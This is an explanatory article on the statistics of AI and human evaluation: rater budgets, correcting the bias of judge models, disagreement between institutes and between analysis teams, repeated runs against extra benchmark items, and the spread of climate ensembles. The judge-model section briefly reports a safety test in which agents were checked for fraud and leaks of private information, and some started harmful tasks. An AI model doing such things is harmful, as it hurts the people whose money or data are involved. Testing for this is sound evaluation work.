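Automated tests can grade a program, but people have to judge whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe, and they disagree. Most researchers collect between one and five ratings per item and keep the most common answer. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed budget of N × K ratings between the number of items (N) and the number of ratings per item (K).

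They answered it with a simulator. For each item i, the simulator draws a set of probabilities βᵢ, one for each possible answer, from a distribution fitted to a real dataset. The simulated raters and a model A give K answers each, all drawn from βᵢ, so model A is as good as a model can be. A worse model, B, draws its K answers from

γᵢ = (1 − ε)βᵢ + εϱᵢ

where ϱᵢ is a random set of probabilities and ε, between 0.1 and 0.4, controls how much worse model B is. The simulator scores both models against the raters and repeats the whole process 1,000 times. It then compares the results with a version in which the two models are equally good.

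The researchers fitted the simulator to five datasets. Toxicity contains 107,620 social media comments, DICES has 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, and D3code has 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries. JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 are two questions about the same 2,000 tweets. The table gives the smallest budget that could distinguish the models at ε = 0.3 and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget. The first measure compares only the most common answers, while the second, total variation, compares the full distribution.

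| Dataset | Most common answer | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| JobsQ1 | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| JobsQ3 | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

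Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. They add that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator divides them well.

A majority vote of five raters can give an unreliable label. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, a majority of five random raters will call it non-toxic 32% of the time, so a second group could easily produce a different answer key. The vote also hides disagreement, because a comment that 60% of people consider toxic usually gets the same label as one that 95% consider toxic.

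Keeping all five ratings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60% of the public would call the comment toxic, and model A calls it toxic 60% of the time and model B 50%. With five ratings and five answers from each model, A's share of "toxic" answers differs from the raters' share by 24.1 points on average, and B's by 25.7. Chance variation hides almost all of the difference between the models. With 100 ratings and 100 answers from each model, the average gaps are 5.5 points for A and 10.5 for B.

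Collecting more ratings per item can make a comparison of two models less reliable when only each model's most common answer counts. That answer becomes more stable for both models, so the worse model, B, gets full credit wherever its most common answer is still right. With a fixed budget, more ratings per item also means fewer items. In one simulation based on Toxicity, with a budget of 2,500 ratings, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rating per item and 23% of the time with 250 ratings per item.

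The large numbers in the last column of the table should be treated with some caution. At 120 ratings per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only about eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulator because model B is worse in the same general way on every item, but a real model might be poor on only some topics. The simulated job tweets are also almost interchangeable. In JobsQ3, the fitted parameters imply that the most common answer has a probability of about 27% on every tweet, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points between tweets. A second tweet therefore adds almost no information, so the simulator can recommend 240 ratings of a single tweet.

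The simulator also increases the number of raters and the number of model answers together, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the raters. The preferred number of ratings per item also depends on the statistical method. For total variation, confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

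Related studies disagree about how best to split a fixed budget between items and ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two on each of n/2. The second result covers only one or two ratings per document, and it concerns the ranking of systems, not the distribution of opinion.

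Raters usually grade many items each, and a strict rater is strict on all of them, so each rater's errors are correlated across items. This lowers the effective number of ratings. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took raters' behaviour across items into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on Toxicity and, with another measure, from 40 to 100 on DICES.

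### Correcting a model judge

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its errors don't average out as the number of answers grows. Another part of the exercise by Seah and colleagues tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. When an agent started a harmful task, then paused to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partial compliance, but a judge sometimes passed it because the harm was incomplete.

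The size of the resulting bias depends on the system under test. Let p be the true share of successful answers, a the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. The judge's score is

q = a·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successes and 25% of failures.

| True success rate | Judge's score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 53% | +13 points |
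| 60% | 67% | +7 points |
| 80% | 81% | +1 point |
| 95% | 91.5% | −3.5 points |

The weakest system gains the most because it produces the most failures for the judge to wrongly accept. The judge's errors multiply every gap between systems by a − f, which is 0.70 here, so a 40-point lead appears as 28 points.

An evaluator can estimate the bias by having people grade a random sample of the answers. If the judge grades all N answers and people also grade n of them, then

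corrected score = judge's score on all N + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the n checked

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Suppose the judge passes 53% of 2,000 answers. People check 200 of them and find 30 failures that the judge accepted and four successes that it rejected. The average difference between the human and judge scores is (4 − 30)/200, or −13 points, so the corrected score is 40%.

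The correction has its own random error. If H is the human grade of an answer and J the judge's grade, both 0 or 1, the standard error of the corrected score is

SE = √[Var(H)/N + (1/n − 1/N) × Var(H − J)]

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 2,000 answers | 53% | 1.1 points |
| People only, 200 answers | 40% | 3.5 points |
| Judge with human correction | 40% | 2.8 points |

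Using the judge alone gives the smallest standard error but the wrong answer. With the correction, the judge's grades are as useful as about 100 extra human grades. Letting the judge grade more answers would hardly help, because most of the remaining error comes from the 200 checks.

A poor judge may not be worth using. If this judge disagreed with people on 41% of answers, always by being too lenient, Var(H − J) would be 0.242. The human grades have a variance of 0.240, so the corrected score would be no more precise than the 200 human grades alone.

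The sample must be random, and it should cover each system and type of task that the evaluator reports separately. On the Farsi tasks, one judge was usually more lenient than the human graders when they disagreed about fraud, but more often stricter when they disagreed about leaks of private information. A correction based on the fraud tasks would have pushed the score for leaks in the wrong direction. The method also treats the human grades as correct, although the human graders in this exercise sometimes disagreed with each other about the same record of an agent's actions.

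### Three institutes test one model

The clearest comparison between evaluators comes from three government institutes in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, in late 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The reading test is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall.

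| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6% | 73.3 ± 0.4% |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5% | 82.7 ± 0.3% |

The report doesn't label the "±" figures, but on GSM8K they match one standard error for the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. By the same calculation, Singapore's first score had a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% interval of about 88.3 to 91.5%. That narrow interval excludes all three final scores.

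The three institutes' scores differed because their programs extracted answers differently and allowed different numbers of tokens, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams found this by sharing code and reading one another's transcripts. Singapore had used the same eight examples as the United States, so its team had little reason to suspect a problem until the scores disagreed.

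The differences on SQuAD2.0 came from legitimate prompting choices. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples, and the Singapore team gave basic instructions with four examples. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and it scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. The relevant lower bound on what the model can do is 82.7%, but the British score may be a better guide for someone planning to use a simple prompt.

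If τ is the standard deviation between teams, the uncertainty of one team's score as an estimate of the average over many teams is

total standard error = √(SE² + τ²)

The three SQuAD2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the total is also about 4.7, roughly 12 times the British standard error. More questions or more runs by the same team would reduce only the first term. However, a standard deviation estimated from three values is imprecise. The institutes also varied their prompts deliberately, so teams trying to agree would probably have differed less.

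In the later exercise, Singapore ran the main fraud and privacy tests, and each institute graded between one and three languages. This saved work, but it made differences between languages hard to tell apart from differences between graders. For instance, both judge models were stricter than people on the Mandarin tasks. The judges may have handled Mandarin differently, or the people who graded it may have been more lenient than the other graders. Only a second team grading the same answers could separate the two explanations.

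### Many analysts, one dataset

Social scientists have measured disagreement between teams on a larger scale. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with dark skin.

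Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect and nine found no significant effect. No team found a significant negative effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. The teams therefore agreed more about the direction of the effect than the range of their results suggests, since the range depends only on the two most extreme results.

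The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and changing those variables can change the question an analysis answers. An analysis that adjusts for a player's position compares players in the same position, while one that leaves it out also includes any effect of who plays where. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data in response to claims that the spread discredits the field. The SQuAD2.0 scores are similarly ambiguous, because one institute measured the model with a carefully refined prompt and another with a basic one.

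In finance, Menkveld, Dreber, Holzmeister and colleagues had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same data for *Nonstandard Errors* (2024). Nonstandard errors are the variation between teams, while standard errors come from sampling. The two were about the same size, and participants underestimated the nonstandard errors. Nonstandard errors fell after the teams received feedback from other researchers.

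If the two errors are equal and independent, the total is √2 times the standard error, so an interval that covers both is 41% wider than the usual one. The ratio was much higher for SQuAD2.0 because the benchmark is large and its standard errors are tiny. On a benchmark with a few dozen items, the choice of items could easily cause more uncertainty than the choice of team.

These experiments varied only the analysis, because every team received finished data. A team that evaluates an AI agent also produces the data, so its scaffold, provider and environment can all affect the result. This gives AI evaluators more ways to differ, though a benchmark limits the differences by fixing the tasks and usually the main measure of success.

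According to the Association for Psychological Science, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend that researchers who can't afford to recruit dozens of teams run every defensible analysis themselves, an approach called multiverse analysis. Testing an agent this way with three scaffolds, four prompts, three temperatures and five providers would mean running 180 combinations. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues reduce the number of combinations a machine-learning experiment has to run by testing some and using a statistical model to predict the rest.

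A multiverse covers only the alternatives one team thinks of. Singapore's team could have run all 180 combinations with the scoring program that misread GSM8K answers, and every score would have contained the error.

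## Whether to spend on more items or more runs

An evaluator who can afford 500 attempts could try 500 items once each or 100 items five times each. Miller's split of a score's variance shows what the choice costs. With b for the between-item variance, w for the within-item variance, n items and K runs, the variance of the score as an estimate for new items is

Var(score) = (b + w/K)/n

If b is the variance between items and w is the variance between runs of the same item, the variance of the mean score is (b + w)/500 for 500 items run once and (5b + w)/500 for 100 items run five times. New items are therefore always the better choice if they cost nothing, but they often cost something, and sometimes no more exist. The precision lost by repeating items instead of adding new ones depends on the ratio of w to b, which differs between benchmarks.

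### One set of results, three intervals

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances on programming problems from the website LeetCode, whose automated judge accepts or rejects each solution. They tested 16 models on 99 recent problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 attempts. The figures below are for the more detailed prompt, and the medians cover 14 models, excluding two whose settings were inconsistent or outside the testers' control.

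GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of problems on average. The 95% interval around that score could have any of three widths.

| Calculation | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Same 99 problems | 4.1 points |
| All 495 attempts pooled as if independent | 8.6 points |
| New problems of the same kind | 18.2 points |

GPT-4.1's between-item variance was 0.188 and its within-item variance was 0.055. Pooling adds the two and divides the sum by 495. If the score is meant to cover new problems, the between-item variance should be divided by 99 instead, because the evaluator sampled only 99 problems. The pooled interval is then too narrow by a median factor of 2.05. If the score is meant to cover only these 99 problems, the between-item variance should be left out, and the pooled interval is too wide by a median factor of 1.96.

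The two factors are similar in size only by coincidence. Let r be the intraclass correlation and K the number of runs per problem. For new problems, the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of √[1 + (K − 1)r]. At the median r of 0.744, this factor is 2.0 for five runs and would be 2.8 for ten. For the same problems, the pooled interval is too wide by a factor of √[1/(1 − r)], which is 2.0 at the median r for any number of runs.

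### Neighbours in the ranking

Zhou and colleagues then compared each model with the one ranked directly below it. They resampled the problems many times, using the same samples for every model, and counted how often the order stayed the same. In 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs, they could not tell at the 95% level which model was better. The unresolved pairs included the top three models, which scored 86.7, 86.1 and 84.0%.

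Scores ranged from 86.7% to 30.9%, so neighbours were 3.7 points apart on average, and 99 problems are too few to detect gaps of that size reliably. The count of 12 doesn't mean that the ranking is mostly noise, because it also depends on how many models were ranked. Adding models within the same range of scores puts neighbours closer together.

### The limit on what repetition can buy

With one run, the variance for new items is (b + w)/n. With unlimited runs it falls to b/n. The most that repetition can reduce the variance is therefore a factor of

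(b + w)/b = 1 + w/b

The median of this limit was 1.34. An interval's width scales with the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. Five runs would narrow it by about 11%. The limit was lowest for Qwen-Turbo, at 1.05, and highest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 1.71, whose interval could narrow by 23%.

Repeated runs helped so little because each model's results rarely changed between runs. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. The limit hardly changed with the shorter prompt, for which the median was 1.29. But the testers set the temperature to 0.3 for most models, and higher temperatures usually make results less consistent. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher limit.

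### What a new item costs

Someone has to write and check every new item, and recent items are especially valuable because models are less likely to have seen them in training. Suppose that each item costs c_p to produce and each attempt costs c_g. A budget B then pays for n = B/(c_p + K·c_g) items. Substituting this into the variance gives

Var(score) = (b + w/K)(c_p + K·c_g)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One is b·c_g·K, which grows with the number of runs, and the other is w·c_p/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs is

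K* = √[(w/b) × (c_p/c_g)]

Zhou and colleagues estimate w/b at 0.28 from the median of each variance. At that ratio, five runs are optimal when a problem costs about 88 times as much as an attempt. They say repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, where K* reaches 1. But the number of runs must be whole, and for a fixed budget a second run reduces the variance only if a problem costs more than 2b/w attempts, or about 7.

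An evaluator needs only a rough estimate of the costs. If problems were ten times as expensive as assumed, 16 runs would be best, but choosing five instead would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If problems were a tenth as expensive as assumed, choosing five would widen it by 9%.

Precision is therefore a weak reason to repeat runs on this benchmark. A better reason is that a single run can't separate b from w, so it gives no estimate of the limit, the model's consistency or the uncertainty for the same 99 problems. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to estimate these, then using the rest of the budget for more problems. The pilot's estimates are rough. With two runs on all 99 problems, the 95% interval for a model's limit was typically 0.54 wide, which is large when the median limit is 1.34.

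Additional prompts draw on the same budget as items and runs. In a test on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed about 80% of the variance to items. Its method added items until none were left, then added prompts, and this roughly halved the error. A plan with one prompt and one attempt per item could not improve further once the items ran out.

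### A coding agent gains more from repetition

Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold is less consistent. It averaged 23.9% over ten runs on SWE-bench Verified, and Bjarnason and colleagues reported a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.4 points, which is enough to estimate both parts.

For 500 independent tasks, the variance of a single run as an estimate for new tasks is about

p(1 − p)/N = 0.239 × 0.761/500 = 0.000364

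The total variance is 0.000364, which gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The variance between runs is 0.014², or 0.000196, which is 54% of the total. The remaining 0.000168 comes from the choice of tasks. Unlimited runs would eliminate only the variance between runs, so they would reduce the total variance by a factor of about 2.2 (0.000364/0.000168) and narrow the interval by 32%.

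| Runs | Standard error, same 500 tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 3 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 points |

After ten runs, the score is precise for the benchmark's own tasks, but the error for new tasks is still more than two thirds of what it was after one run. If 5,000 suitable tasks existed, attempting each once would cut that error to 0.6 points with the same number of attempts. With w/b at about 1.2, a second run of each task is worth the money once adding a new task costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attempt. Checking a software task by hand could easily cost more than that, so repeated runs make more sense here than on LeetCode.

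These figures assume that the 500 tasks are a random sample and that their results are independent. Neither is strictly true. Given the correlation Qiu found between tasks from the same repository, the ten-run error for new tasks would be at least 2 points. The calculation also assumes that nothing, such as a server fault, shifts a whole run's scores up or down, because such a shift would be counted as within-item variance.

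The standard deviation is uncertain after only ten runs. At the lower end of its 95% interval, the limit would be about 1.3, the same as for the median LeetCode model. The same calculation for all 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature gives a median limit of 2.1, but the individual values are erratic, ranging from 1.2 to 15.

Disagreements between attempts at the same task give a steadier estimate than the spread between runs. If a task's within-item variance is v = p(1 − p), five attempts have mixed results with probability 5v − 5v². DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym would have mixed results on 37.4% of tasks, which is possible only if v averages between 0.081 and 0.100. Its limit is therefore 1.6 to 1.8, rather than the 2.0 estimated from the spread. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the same method gives 1.3 to 1.5. Some coding agents clearly gain more from repetition than the median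 LeetCode model, but perhaps less than the figure of 2.2 suggests.

### Comparing two systems

Repetition is worth more when the aim is to compare two systems on the same items. Pairing cancels much of the between-item variance but none of the within-item variance. If d is the variance between items in the difference between the two success rates, the limit becomes

1 + (w_A + w_B)/d

Wang measured these quantities for many pairs of models and found that the run part usually exceeded the item part. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half that from runs, which implies a limit above 5. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from items was about a sixth of that from runs, which implies a limit of 37.

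Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For scores near 50%, the table shows how large the difference between two typical models' scores must be to be statistically significant.

| Comparison | One attempt per problem | Average over many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

This explains much of the disagreement between advocates of more items and advocates of more runs. A company that wants to know how often an agent will fix its bugs gains most from adding new tasks, while a developer testing whether a small change improved a model gains a lot from rerunning existing tasks.

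More runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of tasks. By Bjarnason and colleagues' formula, nine runs per agent can reliably detect a 2-point difference, but only on the same 500 tasks. If two agents like Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym had success rates with a correlation of 0.7 across tasks, the estimate of their difference on new tasks would have a standard error of 1.0 point even after unlimited runs. Reliable detection would then require a true lead of at least 2.8 points. Zhou and colleagues' comparisons were paired and averaged over five runs, but 99 problems were still too few to distinguish most neighbours in the ranking.

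### Repeating only some items

An evaluator doesn't have to repeat every item the same number of times. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) set out to estimate the average of 4,400 recorded results, five for each of 880 problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. If a model always gets the same result when it repeats a problem, one result per problem gives this average exactly, but the evaluator can't tell from one result each whether the model is that consistent.

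Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to take one result for every problem and a second for 220 problems chosen at random. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the unseen results can't change the average much, so the interval can be narrower. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the interval from 1,100 results collected this way was narrower than one from 1,100 results drawn at random, with a median reduction of 31%. On recorded agent attempts, however, it was wider in 138 of 144 conditions. The guarantee covers only the 4,400 planned results, so the interval is no guide to performance on new problems.

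Another approach is to decide as the results come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper, describes a method that keeps sampling where estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned attempts at each, the method removed 57 to 97% of the attempts, depending on the setting, and reached equivalent overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when success rates are close to zero, where one rare success could matter. Part of the reduction comes from planning so many attempts to begin with, because ten attempts at an item that a model always fails are mostly wasted.

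### When people are part of the sample

A score relative to humans also depends on which humans took the test. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted a detective board game into a benchmark with 37 questions from 11 cases. Five computer science undergraduates and a range of AI models played it. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 played it five times each. A normal distribution fitted to the students' scores placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance and GPT-4.1 at the 53rd. The paper then resampled the people, questions and runs, separately and together.

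| Resampled | GPT-5, 95% interval | GPT-4.1, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| Questions | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| People | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

An interval based only on variation between runs would place GPT-4.1 close to the average person. When the uncertainty from people and questions is included, the benchmark barely narrows down the model's percentile. Leelawat and Griffin describe the uncertainty from people and from questions as roughly equal. That fits GPT-5, but for GPT-4.1 the interval from people is more than twice as wide as the interval from questions. Extra runs would do little to reduce the uncertainty in either model's percentile.

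Extra runs would not help much with the raw score either. On the benchmark's scale of 0 to 3, a single run has a standard error of 0.15 from the questions and 0.08 from run-to-run variation, for a total of 0.17. Repetition can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most about 1.3, which is close to the LeetCode figure even though the task is very different.

Even the combined intervals may be too narrow, because resampling five people can't produce anyone better than the best of the five. GPT-5 scored 2.10, while the students averaged 1.43 and the best of them scored 1.80. If human scores are normally distributed, another such student would have about an 8% chance of beating GPT-5 once we account for the uncertainty in estimating both the mean and the spread from five people, compared with the 2% implied by the 98th percentile.

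### The case for a single run

Many evaluators run a benchmark once, mainly because of cost. Nine additional runs would take about 400 GPU-hours for the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on their own hardware. For Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, those runs would reduce the standard error for new tasks from 1.9 to 1.4 points. The money might be better spent on a second benchmark or another scaffold.

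A single run can also have a valid error bar, because Miller's standard error already includes the randomness in each attempt. The interval is somewhat wider than it would be after ten runs.

One run of each model is enough to detect a large gap. Wang found that on many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores with one attempt per item is roughly p(1 − p)/n, where p is one model's accuracy and n is the number of items. For scores near 50%, one run of each model can therefore detect, with 80% power, a true difference of about 14 points on 99 items, 6 points on 500 and 2 points on 5,000. Devstral-2's 32-point lead over DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent would have been obvious from single runs.

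Some developers justify single runs by pointing to a few repeats that came out close together, which is weaker evidence than it seems. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on an early coding agent, reports single runs for most of its results because of the expense. As a check, it gives six runs on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, with an average of 17.9% and a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. But the agent solved 23.9% of tasks in at least one of two attempts. The increase from pass@1 to pass@2 equals the average within-item variance, since

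pass@2 − pass@1 = [1 − (1 − p)²] − p = p(1 − p)

for each task. The difference here is 0.0595, which implies a run-to-run standard deviation of √(0.0595/300), or 1.4 points. If tasks vary independently, six runs would agree as closely as these did only about 2% of the time. The repeats made the agent's score look nearly three times as stable as it probably was.

Another defence is that readers care about which model is better, not about exact scores. Moritz Hardt gives the best argument for this in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He points out that accuracies on image-recognition benchmarks did not carry over even to similar datasets, but that model rankings did to a surprising degree. When researchers trained the main models of the period from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset built to differ from ImageNet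 in everything but size, the ranking stayed the same. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

Hardt doesn't extend this argument to current language models. Developers train them on different data, so one model may have had more training on material like the test, and he suggests giving every model the same training on such material before comparing them. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also change the order of the leaders. Hardt's argument is about whether a ranking carries over to other data, so it isn't evidence that one run is enough to find the ranking.

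The LeetCode results support a modest version of the ranking defence. Although most models could not be reliably distinguished from their neighbours in the ranking, the 95% intervals for the top four models' ranks all lay between first and fourth place, and no other model's interval reached above fifth. Readers could rely on that ranking to choose between broad groups of models, but not between first and second place.

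One run is enough when the gap between two systems' scores is several times the standard error of the difference, both systems were tested on the same items with a suitable setup, and the report gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty from the choice of items. More runs are needed to support claims about consistency, a lead of 2 or 3 points on a few hundred items, or the effect of a small change to a model.

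## How weather and climate ensembles understated uncertainty

Agreement among forecasts is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were so closely correlated that the three models' forecasts provided little more evidence than one model's. Weather forecasters have dealt with this problem for decades, and they can check their forecasts every day. Climate scientists combine models in much the same way, but the outcomes they predict are decades away.

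### How forecasters make an ensemble

A weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and calculates how it will change. Small errors in that estimate grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic. Forecasters therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the observations. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. If 12 of 50 members predict rain, the forecaster can give a 24% chance of rain.

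Science of Doom's *Ensemble Forecasting* (2014) describes an early test of ensembles by the meteorologist Edward Epstein. In 1969, he used a very simple set of atmospheric equations to compare an ensemble with a single forecast from the best estimate of the starting state. The single forecast did considerably worse after three days. It could still be right on a particular occasion, but the ensemble would score better on average.

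Varying the starting state does not cover errors in the model itself. A model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and can't directly represent anything smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate small-scale effects with formulas called parameterizations. One of these gives the heat that evaporation carries from the surface into the air:

LH = L × ρ × C × U × (qₛ − qₐ)

L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, ρ is the density of the air, U is the wind speed, and qₛ and qₐ are the humidity at the surface and in the air above it. C is a coefficient that modellers must estimate. If C is 10% too high, every member will overestimate evaporation by 10% for the same wind and humidity, and the spread among the members will not reveal the error.

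### Rank histograms

An ensemble expresses the right amount of uncertainty if the observed weather behaves like one more member. Forecasters check this with a rank histogram. For each forecast, they sort the members from lowest to highest and record where the observation falls. With 20 members there are 21 possible positions, and if the ensemble is reliable, the observation falls in each equally often over many forecasts. *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) explains how an uneven histogram shows too much or too little spread.

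| Shape of the histogram | Where observations fall | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Equally often in every position | The spread is about right |
| U-shaped | Too often at or beyond the ends | The spread is too small |
| Domed | Too often near the middle | The spread is too large |
| Sloping | Too often towards one end | The forecasts are biased |

Observations outside the ensemble's range, called outliers, fall in the two end positions. By the formula for the next value in a sample, outliers should make up 2/(n + 1) of cases, which is 9.5% for 20 members and 3.9% for 50. If the actual weather has twice the members' standard deviation around the centre of the ensemble, and both are normally distributed, about 37% of observations will fall outside a 20-member ensemble. One day's forecast can't show this problem, because even a reliable ensemble sometimes misses.

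The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the US National Meteorological Center both began regular ensemble forecasts in December 1992. Early ensembles were generally too narrow, and too many observations fell outside them. This produces a U-shaped histogram when observations are ranked against the ensemble members. Seasonal bias can produce the same shape. If a model is too warm in winter and too cold in summer, pooling a whole year of forecasts will put too many observations at both ends of the histogram, even if the spread is right in each season.

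### Remedies for a narrow ensemble

Forecasters perturb the model to account for uncertainty about its parameterizations. They give each member slightly different parameter values, or add random changes to the parameterized effects during the run. In the evaporation example, each member would have its own value of C, so the spread would include uncertainty about C, but not the effect of a process the model leaves out.

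Statistical calibration corrects the finished forecasts by using the record of past errors. The forecaster subtracts the average bias and stretches the ensemble around its mean:

corrected member = ensemble mean − bias + stretch × (member − ensemble mean)

In a reliable ensemble of n members, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean is (1 + 1/n) times the average variance among the members. The stretch that restores this balance is

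stretch = √{mean squared error / [(1 + 1/n) × average variance]}

If 20 members have a typical standard deviation of 1°C, but the ensemble mean has a typical error of 2°C after the bias correction, the spread is stretched by a factor of √(4/1.05), or 1.95. Calibration can correct the average bias and spread regardless of their cause, as long as future errors resemble past ones. A weather service collects new outcomes every day, but a major change to the model may make the old record a poor guide to future errors.

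Adding members to an ensemble reduces sampling error. Small ensembles often miss unusual outcomes. For example, a ten-member ensemble will miss an event with a 5% probability about 60% of the time. *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (Blanusa, López-Zurita and Rasp, 2022) cites evidence that climate ensembles with fewer than 30 members underestimate variability.

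Adding members to an ensemble does not correct a spread that is too small for reasons other than ensemble size. In the example with half the necessary spread, increasing the ensemble from 20 to 50 members lowers the share of outliers from 37% to 27%. But the share expected from a reliable ensemble falls faster, so outliers go from being four times as common as they should be to seven times as common. Running an AI system more times with a single prompt has the same limitation.

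### Climate models are few and related

Climate forecasters have no long record of verified forecasts for the end of a century, so they can't calculate the stretch this way. Much of the debate concerns CMIP3, the third phase of an international project that compares climate models. Its models supplied projections for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

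In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) analysed 23 CMIP3 models from 16 institutions. Modelling centres took part if they had the interest and resources, and most submitted only the model they considered best. Nobody had selected the models to cover the plausible range. An ensemble of best estimates may leave out extreme outcomes that the modellers themselves would consider possible.

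The choice of models can reverse a comparison between scenarios. Projections for 2100 appeared more uncertain under two lower-emission scenarios than under a high-emission one, although uncertainty should grow with warming. Fewer models had run the high-emission scenario, and when Knutti and colleagues kept only the models that had run all three, the ranges for the lower-emission scenarios shrank considerably. A table of AI scores can mislead in the same way if different models appear on different benchmarks.

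Jewson and Hawkins argue that the spread of projections in the CMIP3 climate model ensemble is probably too small. Modelling groups share methods and results, and all the models rely on approximations. Developers have also tuned the models to past climate, so a good match with past climate is weak evidence of future accuracy. None of these problems points to a warm or cold bias, so Jewson and Hawkins see no reason to doubt that temperatures will rise, but they are less sure how far the average projection could be from the truth.

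Allowing for correlation can make a forecast too uncertain to use. In their follow-up paper, Jewson and Hawkins considered how 14 models expected UK winter rainfall to change. They compared using the models' average with assuming no change at all. By the statistical criterion they chose, the average is the better forecast only if its size, measured in standard deviations of the models' spread, exceeds

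√[exp(ln n / n) − 1]

For 14 models, this threshold is 0.455. With an assumed correlation of 0.75, correcting for dependence doubles the standard deviation, and the predicted change stayed below the threshold until about 2025. Until then, a forecaster would have done better to assume no change.

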